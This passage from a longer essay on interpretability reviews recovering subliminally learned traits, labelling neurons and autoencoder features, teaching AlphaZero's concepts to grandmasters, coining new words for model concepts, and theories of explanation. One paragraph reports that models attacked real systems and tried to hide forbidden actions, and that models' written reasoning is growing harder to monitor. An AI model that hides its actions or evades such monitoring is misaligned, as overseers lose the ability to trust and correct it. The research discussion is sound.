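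Researchers can also recover the trait in words. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would best help the original model predict the numbers. They first adjusted a list of numbers that stood in for the instruction, then had the model put that list into words and kept the sentences that best helped it predict the data. The resulting instruction named the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. When GPT-5.4-mini instead looked at examples from the data and proposed instructions, it named the animal in none of 20 runs.

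Amjith and colleagues identified the trait using only the student's weights. They compared the changes training had made to the weights with the directions for 12,688 English words. The correct trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the other six, the top-ranked word was close in meaning, such as "kitten" for cat.

Egan and colleagues used a method that needs no list of words. They trained copies of a model on several unrelated tasks, with all the data from the same teacher, and looked for the change in weights that was most consistent across tasks. Exaggerating that change made the model bring up the teacher's favourite animal in answers about other subjects. The method returns a direction even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody still has to interpret it. The researchers with Z17 face the same problem, though the interpretation turned out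 to be easy here.

People therefore cannot see the trait in the lists of numbers, but the trait itself is an ordinary human concept that the right tools can find in the model. The effect may be fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect appeared when they trained a small add-on to the weights (LoRA), a common way to save money, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also mostly vanished if the student's general instructions differed between training and testing.

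Some traits that transfer this way are harder to put into words. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to imitate a small network with 420 random parameters, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts, with all digits removed. The student had to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, since training on the text alone did not work. The student then explained 38% of the variation in the small network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Adding a single direction to the original model's activations did as well as the student on familiar inputs, but explained only 11% of the variation on unfamiliar ones, compared with the student's 29%. The researchers could write down all 420 parameters, so a complete mathematical description of what the teacher had learned to imitate exists, but a search through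 English words would not find it.

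## How much of a network's interior can be labelled in plain language?

In 2023, researchers could find a plain-language meaning for fewer than 2% of the neurons in an early language model. By late 2026, one estimate for a newer model was about 90%. Models and tools improved in between, but the two figures also come from different tests, and a label can pass some tests while missing most of what a neuron does.

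### How to score a label

Most automated scoring follows the method OpenAI used on GPT-2. One model writes a label for a unit, such as a neuron or an autoencoder feature, and a second model uses only the label to predict the unit's activation at every token of a text. The score is often the correlation between the predictions and the real activations, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

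For example, suppose that we record a unit over 1,000 tokens. Its activation is 10 on ten tokens, all of them the word "lease". It is 1 on another 190 tokens, scattered through chess commentary, code and knitting patterns, and 0 on the other 800. Someone labels the unit "the word 'lease'", so the second model predicts 10 for every "lease" and 0 everywhere else. The real activations average 0.29 and the predictions 0.10, with standard deviations of about 1.052 and 0.995. The average product of the two is 1.00, so

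correlation = (1.00 − 0.29 × 0.10) ÷ (1.052 × 0.995) ≈ 0.93.

This is an excellent score, but the label misses 95% of the tokens on which the unit is active, and those tokens account for about two-thirds of its total activation. Correlation depends on squared activations, so one activation of 10 counts about as much as a hundred activations of 1.

Detection tests are easier still, because a judge only has to decide whether a passage activates the unit. If all the active passages come from the unit's strongest activations and the rest are random text, a judge given the label "the word 'lease'" will get almost every passage right.

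A label can also describe when a neuron is active and miss what the neuron then does. The neurons in this debate are inside the perceptrons. Each perceptron computes a long list of numbers, one per neuron, and its update to the model's activation is

update = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …,

where a is a neuron's activation on the current input and w is a fixed list of numbers that the neuron adds in proportion. Labels based on input passages describe a, but not w. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic, give the example of a neuron in a Llama model that pushes the model towards the word "John". It does this when the text is about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper, and also when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron activates does not mention John.

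### What autoencoders leave out

The figure of under 2% comes from OpenAI's 2023 attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2. Nick Cammarata, who started the project, recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the team's most generous measure. Anthropic's 2023 results were no better. The median neuron in a small model scored 0 on a scale from 0 to 14, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Towards Monosemanticity* that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding, and turned to sparse autoencoders.

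Autoencoder features are often easier to label, but they do not add up to the whole activation. What the autoencoder actually provides is

h = (a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + a₃f₃ + …) + e,

where e is everything it failed to rebuild. Engels and colleagues have studied this error under the name "dark matter". Even if every feature had a perfect label, none of the labels would describe e.

To see how much e matters, researchers replace h with the rebuilt version, let the model continue, and measure its loss, which is higher when its predictions are worse. They often report how much of the loss they "recovered" compared with setting the activation to zero. If the loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the rebuilt activation, and rises to 10 with zeros, the recovered share is (10 − 2.4) ÷ (10 − 2) = 95%. This figure makes the rebuilt activation seem more complete than it is, because setting the activation to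 zero does so much damage that almost any replacement looks good by comparison.

Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, proposed measuring the damage an autoencoder does to a model by how much training it would undo. By that estimate, inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at one layer made a model about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Inserting autoencoders at several layers could make things worse. Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, agreed with the general point but said the conversion into computing power is hard to get right. Later autoencoders may also do better. Bushnaq also warned that an autoencoder could miss half of a model's features, or even 90% of them, and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. This warning does not depend on the exact computing-power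 figure.

The equation for neurons has no such error term, because the neurons' contributions add up to exactly the perceptron's update. Any shortfall in an explanation made of labelled neurons therefore comes from the labels. This is a good reason to try neurons again, provided that people can label them.

### Cammarata's case for neurons

Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in an essay that neurons can be labelled in plain language. The essay begins with a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, that seemed to respond to both cats and cars. This neuron persuaded many researchers that networks pack unrelated concepts together. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape shared by cat faces and the fronts of cars. If so, the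 neuron always detected a single feature, and researchers missed it because they were looking for an object rather than a shape. This reading is easy to test, because the neuron should also respond to other things with the same shape.

Cammarata also reinterprets a circuit that he and Chris Olah found in the same network in 2019, in which a car feature appeared to spread into dog neurons. They had concluded that the network was storing the car feature in the dog neurons for later neurons to retrieve. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit like it.

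Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata blames problems in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. After he applied improvements that are now standard, without changing the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, rather than mixing more unrelated concepts as they would if networks responded to a lack of space by packing such concepts together. A small network might have one neuron for many kinds of car, where a large one has separate neurons for particular cars.

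The estimate of about 90% is for the language model Qwen3-32B. Its neurons can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each neuron's two signs, or "poles", separately. In preliminary audits, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About another 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood.

The percentage depends heavily on what counts as "related". One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A *Titanic* neuron also activates more weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata regards such growth as reasonable generalisation. It may be, but most pairs of topics have some connection, and someone who has already seen the passages can usually find it. Cammarata acknowledges that the percentage changes with the cut-off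 for weak activations and with what counts as one thing, and advises against treating it as precise.

A better test is whether a label predicts what a neuron will do on new text. At Goodfire, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues ran several such tests on a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). It is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to a few of its many small perceptrons. Given only a neuron's description, a judge could tell passages that activated it from random text with 95% accuracy. Another model used the descriptions to write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

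The hardest test was replacing the neuron. The researchers removed it, measured the damage to the model, and then put in activations that a judge had predicted from the description. These undid 73% of the damage that could be undone. So the descriptions were good enough to recognise a neuron's passages most of the time, but noticeably worse as a substitute for the neuron. The replacement test also covered only strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus by showing that removing the weakest 92.2% of activations among the expert neurons raised the loss by only 2.9%. The 190 weak activations in the "lease" example might therefore make little difference to a real model. But 2.9% is an average, and an auditor would want to know whether the damage was spread evenly or fell mostly on a few rare situations.

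### How many labels does one token need?

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models. For each model, it reported the smallest share of neurons that could be kept on each token without raising the loss by more than 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, this share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. The smaller share does not imply a simpler explanation, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons and the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number also rose in the three other families with conventional perceptrons, though in one of them only by a factor of 1.4.

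At ten words each, labels for 286,000 neurons would come to almost 3 million words for a single token. An explanation that long would be unreadable even if every label were in plain English. Explaining one particular behaviour may require far fewer neurons, since most of the 286,000 probably have little to do with it, but someone would still have to find the relevant ones.

The same tests suggest that the model Goodfire chose looks simpler than most. One of its perceptrons handles every token, and Tigges and colleagues left it out. When inneratom-ai included it, the share of active neurons kept under Goodfire's rule rose from about 8% to 18%. Ranking all the neurons together lowered the share to 12%.

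### One concept at a time

Shone and Dunlap also defend neurons, but they look at what a neuron adds to the activation on a particular occasion. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron can still respond to many kinds of input while adding only one concept. The "John" neuron, for example, responds to hacking tools and to Gospels, but adds the same name each time. Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles and Shone and Dunlap's 1% is a share of occasions, so they aren't estimates of the same quantity.

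Two further results bear on whether people could build explanations out of neurons. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them, so a label for what a neuron adds does not need rewriting at each layer. They also switched neurons off to study how models recall facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts that people could understand.

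In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap tested the labels on practical tasks. Neurons chosen partly by their descriptions detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steered models' behaviour about as well as trained methods, and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that further training had added to a model. The labels therefore carry useful information.

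### Can a list of labels show what it leaves out?

These successes would not persuade someone who thinks researchers find human concepts because they look for them. Pierucci and colleagues argue that methods that start from human categories, such as probes, are very good at finding where human and machine concepts overlap but reveal little about how much lies outside that overlap.

Suppose a team builds probes for 500 human concepts and finds 450 of them in a model. Its success rate would be 90% whether the model used 450 distinctions in total or 10,000, because the team divided by the number of concepts it tried, not the number the model has. A team can make the same mistake when starting from the model's features. If it extracts 10,000 features and studies only the 6,000 with good labels, all the features it studies will have good labels because it has excluded the rest.

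Pierucci and colleagues are right about probes, but their argument is weaker against a study of neurons. The list of neurons is fixed before anyone tries to label them, so those that nobody can label still count as failures. Cammarata's failure rate of 2 to 4% comes from such a count. If much of what Qwen3-32B does depended on single neurons that track something no person could describe, we would expect a higher rate, unless the labellers were too lenient. Autoencoders also derive their list of features from the network, but they rely on assumptions about what features are like, and the list omits the error term.

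A lenient test is a serious worry because a labeller that has to write something will write the nearest human concept. A description such as "commitments and deadlines" might be close enough to separate Z17's passages from random text while missing the distinction that the model makes. The replacement test is stricter, and its missing 27% could include distinctions of this kind. It could equally come from descriptions that name the right concept but predict the wrong strength, and the tests so far do not separate the two. Shone and Dunlap face a similar difficulty in interpreting what neurons add. They use the J-lens, which shows which words a pattern in the activations makes the model more likely to produce later. If a neuron did something that never showed up as a tendency towards particular words, the J-lens would be poorly suited to detecting it.

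A study of single neurons can also miss anything the model spreads across many of them. Z17 is a direction, and it might be a weighted sum of several hundred neurons. Each neuron could have an accurate label, such as "due dates" or "row counts", and nobody would find Z17 by reading the labels one by one. Cammarata accepts that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects that neurons do not pack concepts together, because the interference would create too much noise. She does expect packing in the running activation that all the neurons write to, because it has to carry everything the layers pass to one another in a much smaller space. If she is right, the neurons could have clean labels and the activation between layers would still be hard to read.

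*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues, in reply to Goodfire, that what the labels show depends on the prompts researchers use. Researchers took up interpretability partly to predict what models will do in untested situations, but a label drawn from ordinary text may be wrong in the situation an auditor cares about, even if it is accurate for that text.

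To find members of X, researchers would rank neurons, and directions across neurons, by how much removing each one changes the model's behaviour, and only then try to label them. They would report the share of the total effect that comes from neurons and directions nobody could label. Goodfire's replacement test comes close to this for single neurons, but not for combinations of neurons.

### Labelled parts and explained behaviour

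Reactions to Cammarata's essay were sharply divided. Newsroom America, summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, gives three objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and thinks it makes the hard problems no easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on formal explanations of networks, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Nanda finds the work interesting but doesn't think it greatly changes the overall prospects. He also thinks it stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026).

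Potts's objection is somewhat weaker now, because Goodfire published its test results three weeks later. Hilton's objection still stands, and his 0.01% is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because Cammarata estimates the share of parts that have an identifiable job, while Hilton estimates the share of the model's behaviour that anyone can explain.

Labels for neurons, however clear, do not by themselves explain why a network behaves as it does. They are like the column headings in a bank's spreadsheet for deciding on loans, such as "income", "age" or "missed payments". A rejected customer who reads all the headings still does not know why the bank refused the loan, because the reason is in the formulas that combine the columns. Similarly, to explain why an AI agent stopped to ask for confirmation, researchers would need to know which neurons were involved, how strongly each affected the next,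 and what would have happened if one had been different.

Small gaps in the labels also add up. If a behaviour depended on 20 neuron poles chosen at random, and 90% of all poles had one main job, the chance that all 20 did would be 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. This calculation is too pessimistic, because real behaviours do not use random neurons and a pole with two related jobs is not a serious problem. But it shows why being able to label most poles does not mean being able to label everything a behaviour depends on. Cammarata agrees that some readers have taken the essay too far, and does not present it as a full solution.

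### Two teams change course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams have moved away from trying to label everything. Google DeepMind's team announced its change first, ten months before Cammarata's essay. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI go well. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda explains that the team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, trying to improve "pretty mediocre metrics" of how well the autoencoders rebuilt a model in an interpretable way. He thinks he learned little from the first half of that year. In another project, subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another worked, while several more elaborate methods proved useless.

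Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026 (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its main aim had been to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. Over the previous year, it had turned to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to research that describes models at other levels of abstraction.

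Reading what models write may be becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Lindsey therefore wants tools that inspect activations directly. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to know what led to these actions and cannot wait for a complete account of the model.

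These reasons concern urgency, not whether a full decomposition is possible. But the new priorities affect how likely anyone is to find something like Z17. A monitor for hidden misbehaviour has to start from a human idea of misbehaviour, so it has the same bias as a probe. An incident investigation starts from what the model did and works backwards through the activations, so it may find a cause that nobody has a word for.

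## Can people learn the concepts that a model has and they lack?

Four of the world's strongest chess players got better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples of ideas that researchers had extracted from its network. This suggests that people can learn at least some of a model's concepts, although the study was small and had no control group. Other researchers have coined new words for such concepts but have so far taught them only to models.

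### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero's chess network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, but *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) found that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that human players lacked.

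They began with positions in which two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. There were 3,974 of these, according to Schut (2025), in *How Machine Learning Models Encode Knowledge*, a doctoral thesis that retells the study. In each position, the researchers compared AlphaZero's preferred continuation with worse ones that the search had also explored. They assumed that some concept explained the preference, and that the concept was a direction v in the network's activations. If z⁺ₜ is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ is the activation after t moves of a worse one, they looked for the v with

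the smallest |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + … such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t.

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. As with the penalty in a sparse autoencoder, keeping the sum of sizes small leaves most entries of v at zero. (As printed, the formula would accept a v made entirely of zeros, so in practice it also needs a minimum gap between the two sides.)

For example, suppose activations have three entries, and that after one move the preferred continuation gives (2, 5, 1) and a worse one gives (2, 3, 4). Then v = (0, 1, 0) works, because 5 is more than 3, and v = (0, 0, −1) also works, because −1 is more than −4. One comparison is therefore not enough to identify the concept involved, so the researchers narrowed the choice by adding many worse continuations that branched off at different moves.

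The researchers tested the method on themes that chess teachers already use. For one set of strategic themes, the directions satisfied the constraints in 92% of unseen cases. Adding a theme's direction to AlphaZero's activations could also make it better at puzzles on that theme.

### Filtering for teachable and new concepts

Many of the extracted directions applied to only one position or represented something players already knew. To remove the first kind, the researchers tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each concept. This version chose the same move as the finished version in less than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it to match the finished version's move probabilities on some of these positions and tested it on others. For comparison, they trained a second copy of the earlier version on random positions from AlphaZero's games.

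Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more on that concept than students trained on random positions. After 50 passes through a small set of examples, they reached a level that took AlphaZero at least 10,000 steps of ordinary training. Choosing students in this way removed 97.6% of the concepts.

To test whether the concepts were new, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They extracted a set of basic directions from each collection. They kept a concept only if, for every number of directions used, AlphaZero's directions could rebuild it more accurately than the same number of human ones. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

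The novelty test compares games rather than what players know. It would count an idea that seldom comes up in human games as new, even if a grandmaster already understood it.

### Testing four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all of whom have held world titles. Each worked on three or four concepts, different for each player. They first attempted four puzzles per concept, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally attempted four new puzzles per concept. Nobody told them what the concepts were, and an answer counted as correct only if it was AlphaZero's move.

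The journal version of the study, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, gives the number of puzzles each player solved:

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

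The published table gives the last change as 6 points, but the counts work out to 9. Together the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

In a puzzle illustrating one of the concepts, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then moved it back to the grandmaster's square. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king, which made a queen sacrifice worthwhile several moves later. The grandmaster called AlphaZero's move "clever". The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before studying it and two of four new ones afterwards.

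### Did the grandmasters learn the concepts?

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. Scores rose on eight concepts, fell on two and stayed the same on three. If each concept counts as one observation, these results imply a standard error of at least 0.32. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would occur about 11% of the time. Schut and colleagues describe the study as a proof of concept.

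The players may also have learned something more general, such as to look for the kinds of moves that a chess engine would consider. Schut acknowledges that the study did not test for this by measuring improvement on a concept the players had not studied, but doubts that the effect was large, because top players already work with engines all the time. However, the student networks had shown a similar effect, since training on one concept's positions also improved their play on random positions. The researchers controlled for this in the networks, and could have done the same for people by having some players study AlphaZero's continuations from unrelated positions.

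Scoring players on whether they chose AlphaZero's move could also miss real learning, because a player could understand an idea and have good reasons not to use it. In the final round, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another. In one position, AlphaZero forced an immediate draw. A grandmaster who saw this objected that other moves also drew and gave a human opponent more chances to go wrong.

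A correct move, however, does not show that a player understood the plan behind it. On another concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in the first round but missed a quiet queen move that was part of the plan, and later failed a puzzle on the same concept.

Even where the players did learn, it is unclear exactly what they learned. The researchers describe the bishop concept as using the opponent's weaknesses for longer-term goals, but they admit that this description may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the concept's examples have in common. They also drew a graph linking AlphaZero's concepts to human ones that tend to occur in the same positions. The graph contained 29% of all possible links, so it gives only a rough idea of what any one concept means.

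The players most likely learned something useful from AlphaZero, some of it specific to the concepts. If so, people can learn to use a machine concept before anyone can define it. Outsiders cannot easily check this because the researchers published the puzzles but not AlphaZero's code or the players' individual answers.

### New words for machine concepts

Chess players can learn from puzzles because each puzzle has a move to find. In most other areas, people would need some way to talk about a machine concept, which is why Hewitt and colleagues proposed coining new words in their 2025 position paper. They argue that a good word has a useful level of abstraction. A word for the exact arrangement of the chairs around one table would almost never come up, while "thing" applies to so much that it conveys very little. Similarly, a full circuit diagram of a network would be too specific, and a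 test score for the whole network would be too general.

They also think new words would help researchers avoid wishful interpretation. In 2017, OpenAI found a neuron that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word would have reminded researchers that what the neuron tracks may differ from sentiment in ways they had not yet discovered.

To teach a model a new word, researchers add it to the model's vocabulary and give it an embedding, the list of numbers with which the model starts for each token. They then collect prompts containing the word, each with a chosen response that shows the concept and a rejected one that does not. Training looks for the embedding E that minimises

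the average over all examples of L(prompt, chosen response, rejected response),

where L is smaller when the model finds the chosen response more likely, especially compared with the rejected one. All the model's other numbers stay frozen. If a user leaves the word out, the model therefore behaves exactly as before.

Hewitt and colleagues tried this on Gemma, a Google model. They trained a new word to replace "ensure" in requests for responses of a certain length. Gemma never produced the longer responses they asked for when the request used "ensure", but it often did when the request used the new word.

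Another word stood for diversity. The researchers repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. It nearly always said 5 or 7, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, compared with 69% for ten random guesses. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

These two words taught the model human concepts, but a third, "good", was meant to teach people one of the model's. Gemma scored several of its own responses to each prompt, and the researchers trained the word on the best and worst. Gemma then gave its responses an average score of 3.8 out of 5 when asked for "extremely good" ones, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not good" ones. Asking for "extremely not good" responses could produce a refusal, even for a tiramisu recipe, and refusals were often what Gemma scored lowest. So the word revealed something about Gemma's standards,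 although the difference in scores was modest and the scores alone would have revealed the same thing.

Researchers could coin a word for Z17 in the same way, using the model's responses with Z17 raised and with Z17 removed. They could then ask the model for a "Z17 answer", but they would still have to work out what the word meant.

### Asking the model for a definition

One way to find out is to ask the model, as Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) did in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained new words for seven simple concepts in a small Gemma model, using 2,100 examples for each. The model could sometimes define these words, although they had not trained it on definitions. It defined the word for incorrect answers as "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers".

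A model can also invent a definition. To check, the researchers replace the new word in the prompt with the definition and see whether the model behaves in the same way. They call this plug-in evaluation, and score it by

(score with the definition − normal score) ÷ (score of the training examples − normal score).

For flattery, normal responses scored 1.6 out of 10 and the training examples 8.5, so a definition that raised the score to 5.05 would close half the gap. For the longer definitions, the model answered 12 questions about each word and a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, turned its answers into one instruction. The researchers also tested single words that the model had offered as synonyms. The table shows how much of the gap each closed:

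| Concept | New word | Longer definition | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

On average, the definitions worked almost as well as the words they defined. But a definition can score well while describing a different concept. For example, the training examples for "wrong answers" were factually wrong or otherwise flawed, while the definition called for being unhelpful, replying with a random word or string of characters, and perhaps refusing. Such replies also count as wrong, and the definition scored even higher than the training examples.

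The same thing could happen with Z17. The instruction "Ask the user for confirmation often" might have almost exactly the same effect as raising Z17, but an auditor would not learn from it when Z17 is active or what Z17 responds to.

Some of the synonyms look unrelated to the concept. In an informal experiment, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms of its word for one-sentence answers. Gemma wrongly described the word as Ancient Greek for "not" or "without", and listed "lack" as one of ten synonyms. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. It also worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been given the new word, cutting the median from 37 sentences to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms.

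Unlike "lack", another proposed synonym, "record", had no effect on length, so being an odd word does not by itself explain the effect of "lack". Other synonyms may partly reflect how the training began. The embedding for "frequent use of 'like'" started as a copy of the one for "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "single" itself. These barely affected how often the model used "like". A list of synonyms therefore needs testing before it is used as a guide to a model's concepts.

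People already had all seven concepts. The same paper comes closer to a machine concept with a new word for responses that a Gemini model assigns a higher probability than a reference response. People cannot easily see this property. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. This shows that a word can convey an unfamiliar distinction to a model, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn the distinction.

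### Are new words necessary?

One of several objections the position paper answers is that the gap between human and machine concepts will close by itself as models get larger, just as models have become much better at writing and coding. Hewitt and colleagues reply that superhuman systems will probably widen the gap, because people do not yet know how to do what those systems can do. But greater skill need not come from new concepts. Even if models converged with one another, that would not by itself close the gap with people.

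AlphaZero gives a better reason to expect a lasting gap. Schut and colleagues suggest that it plays differently from people partly because it has different aims. It assumes a perfect opponent and gains nothing by winning quickly, whereas people get tired, run short of time and hope for mistakes. Training a larger network with the same aims would still do little to move it toward the human approach.

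Another objection is that existing words are enough, because people can always combine them into a longer description. Hewitt and colleagues largely concede this, but reply that long descriptions are impractical. Without the word "house", people would have to describe a house every time they mentioned one, and they could not form words like "houseboat". This is a good argument for new words, but it does not show that people need them to understand AI. The plug-in results don't settle this either, because definitions did well on concepts such as "short answers", which already had a brief English description.

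### What people could not be taught

The chess study does not show what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the researchers chose concepts that a network could learn from examples and taught them to some of the best players in the world. The researchers warn that other concepts may be intrinsically hard for people because of how people think or how much they can calculate. In one puzzle, AlphaZero kept the queens on the board, which was safe only because of a tactical reply several moves later. A grandmaster admired the idea but said they would have been worried to try it. People may understand an idea like this and still be unable to tell when it works.

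Failure to learn is also hard to interpret. When a grandmaster did not learn a concept, the researchers could not tell whether the concept was too difficult or four examples were too few.

There may also be too many concepts to teach. If a person could learn one feature of a sparse autoencoder in an hour, learning a dictionary of 10,000 features would take about five years of full-time work and would cover only one layer of one model. Hewitt and colleagues object that exhaustive maps of a network's features do not scale to large models, and a vocabulary with a word for every feature has the same problem. People would have to choose which concepts to learn, and they could easily leave out one that mattered.

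For a single important variable, though, an auditor could use the design of the chess study. One group would study passages marked with the strength of Z17, while a control group studied passages marked for some other feature. Both groups would then predict Z17 on new passages. If the first group did clearly better, people could learn to recognise Z17, whether or not they could define it. If neither group succeeded but a small program did, the auditor could use the program to predict Z17 without understanding it.

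## Does an account that nobody can read still explain anything?

Even if nobody understands Z17, a program that predicts it might explain the agent's behaviour rather than just forecast it. Whether it does depends on what an explanation is, and philosophers of science have two main answers, which lead to different conclusions about this kind of case.

### Two views of explanation

Wesley Salmon and Carl Craver have defended the ontic view, which holds that an explanation is the mechanism that produces an event, or a true description of that mechanism. A burst pipe explains a flooded kitchen even if nobody finds the pipe. If this view is right, an accurate account of a network explains the network's behaviour even if only a program can use it.

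On the epistemic view, an explanation has to give somebody understanding. Henk de Regt holds that scientists need theories that are intelligible to them, and suggests testing this by whether they can see roughly what follows from a theory without doing exact calculations. Someone who knows that a gas is made of moving molecules can tell that heating a sealed can will raise the pressure, without calculating how much. Nobody can look at a list of a model's 7 billion parameters and tell in this way what the model will do.

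Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and the right answer depends on what the person asking has in mind. "Why did the agent ask for confirmation?" could mean why it asked instead of going ahead, or why it asked about this file and not the previous one. The model's parameters contain the information needed for both answers but don't determine which one the person wants.

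The two views also disagree about accounts that people can read but are not strictly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that epistemic explanations may use idealisations that make something easier to predict without matching what is really there.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define the explanations that mechanistic interpretability seeks by four conditions. An explanation must be about the network itself rather than the product built around it (model-level), refer to things that exist in the network (ontic), trace the steps from cause to effect without gaps (causal-mechanistic), and be possible to prove wrong (falsifiable). None of these conditions requires that a person be able to read the explanation. But in the same paper, they describe explanations as a means of understanding and argue that the best one depends on which concepts its reader already has and what the reader wants to do with it.

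Their definition is therefore ontic, while their aim is epistemic. The two are compatible as long as people can understand whatever a true account contains, as explanatory optimism assumes. If Z17 is a truly alien concept, a true account of the agent could meet all four conditions without helping anyone understand the agent.

The ontic conditions are also too easy to meet on their own. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an account behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's activations. By that standard, the most faithful account of a network is the network itself, which researchers already have.

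### When is an account more than a copy?

An unreadable account is worth more than a copy of the model if it passes three tests:

1. It is shorter than the model, or cheaper to use.
2. It predicts what would happen under changes that nobody has tried.
3. It could be false.

The first test reflects the link Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw between understanding and compression, and the other two follow from their requirement that explanations be causal and falsifiable. None of the three tests involves a reader. For example, suppose we want to explain when an agent asks for confirmation. The agent runs on the network with 7 billion parameters, which take up 112 billion bits.

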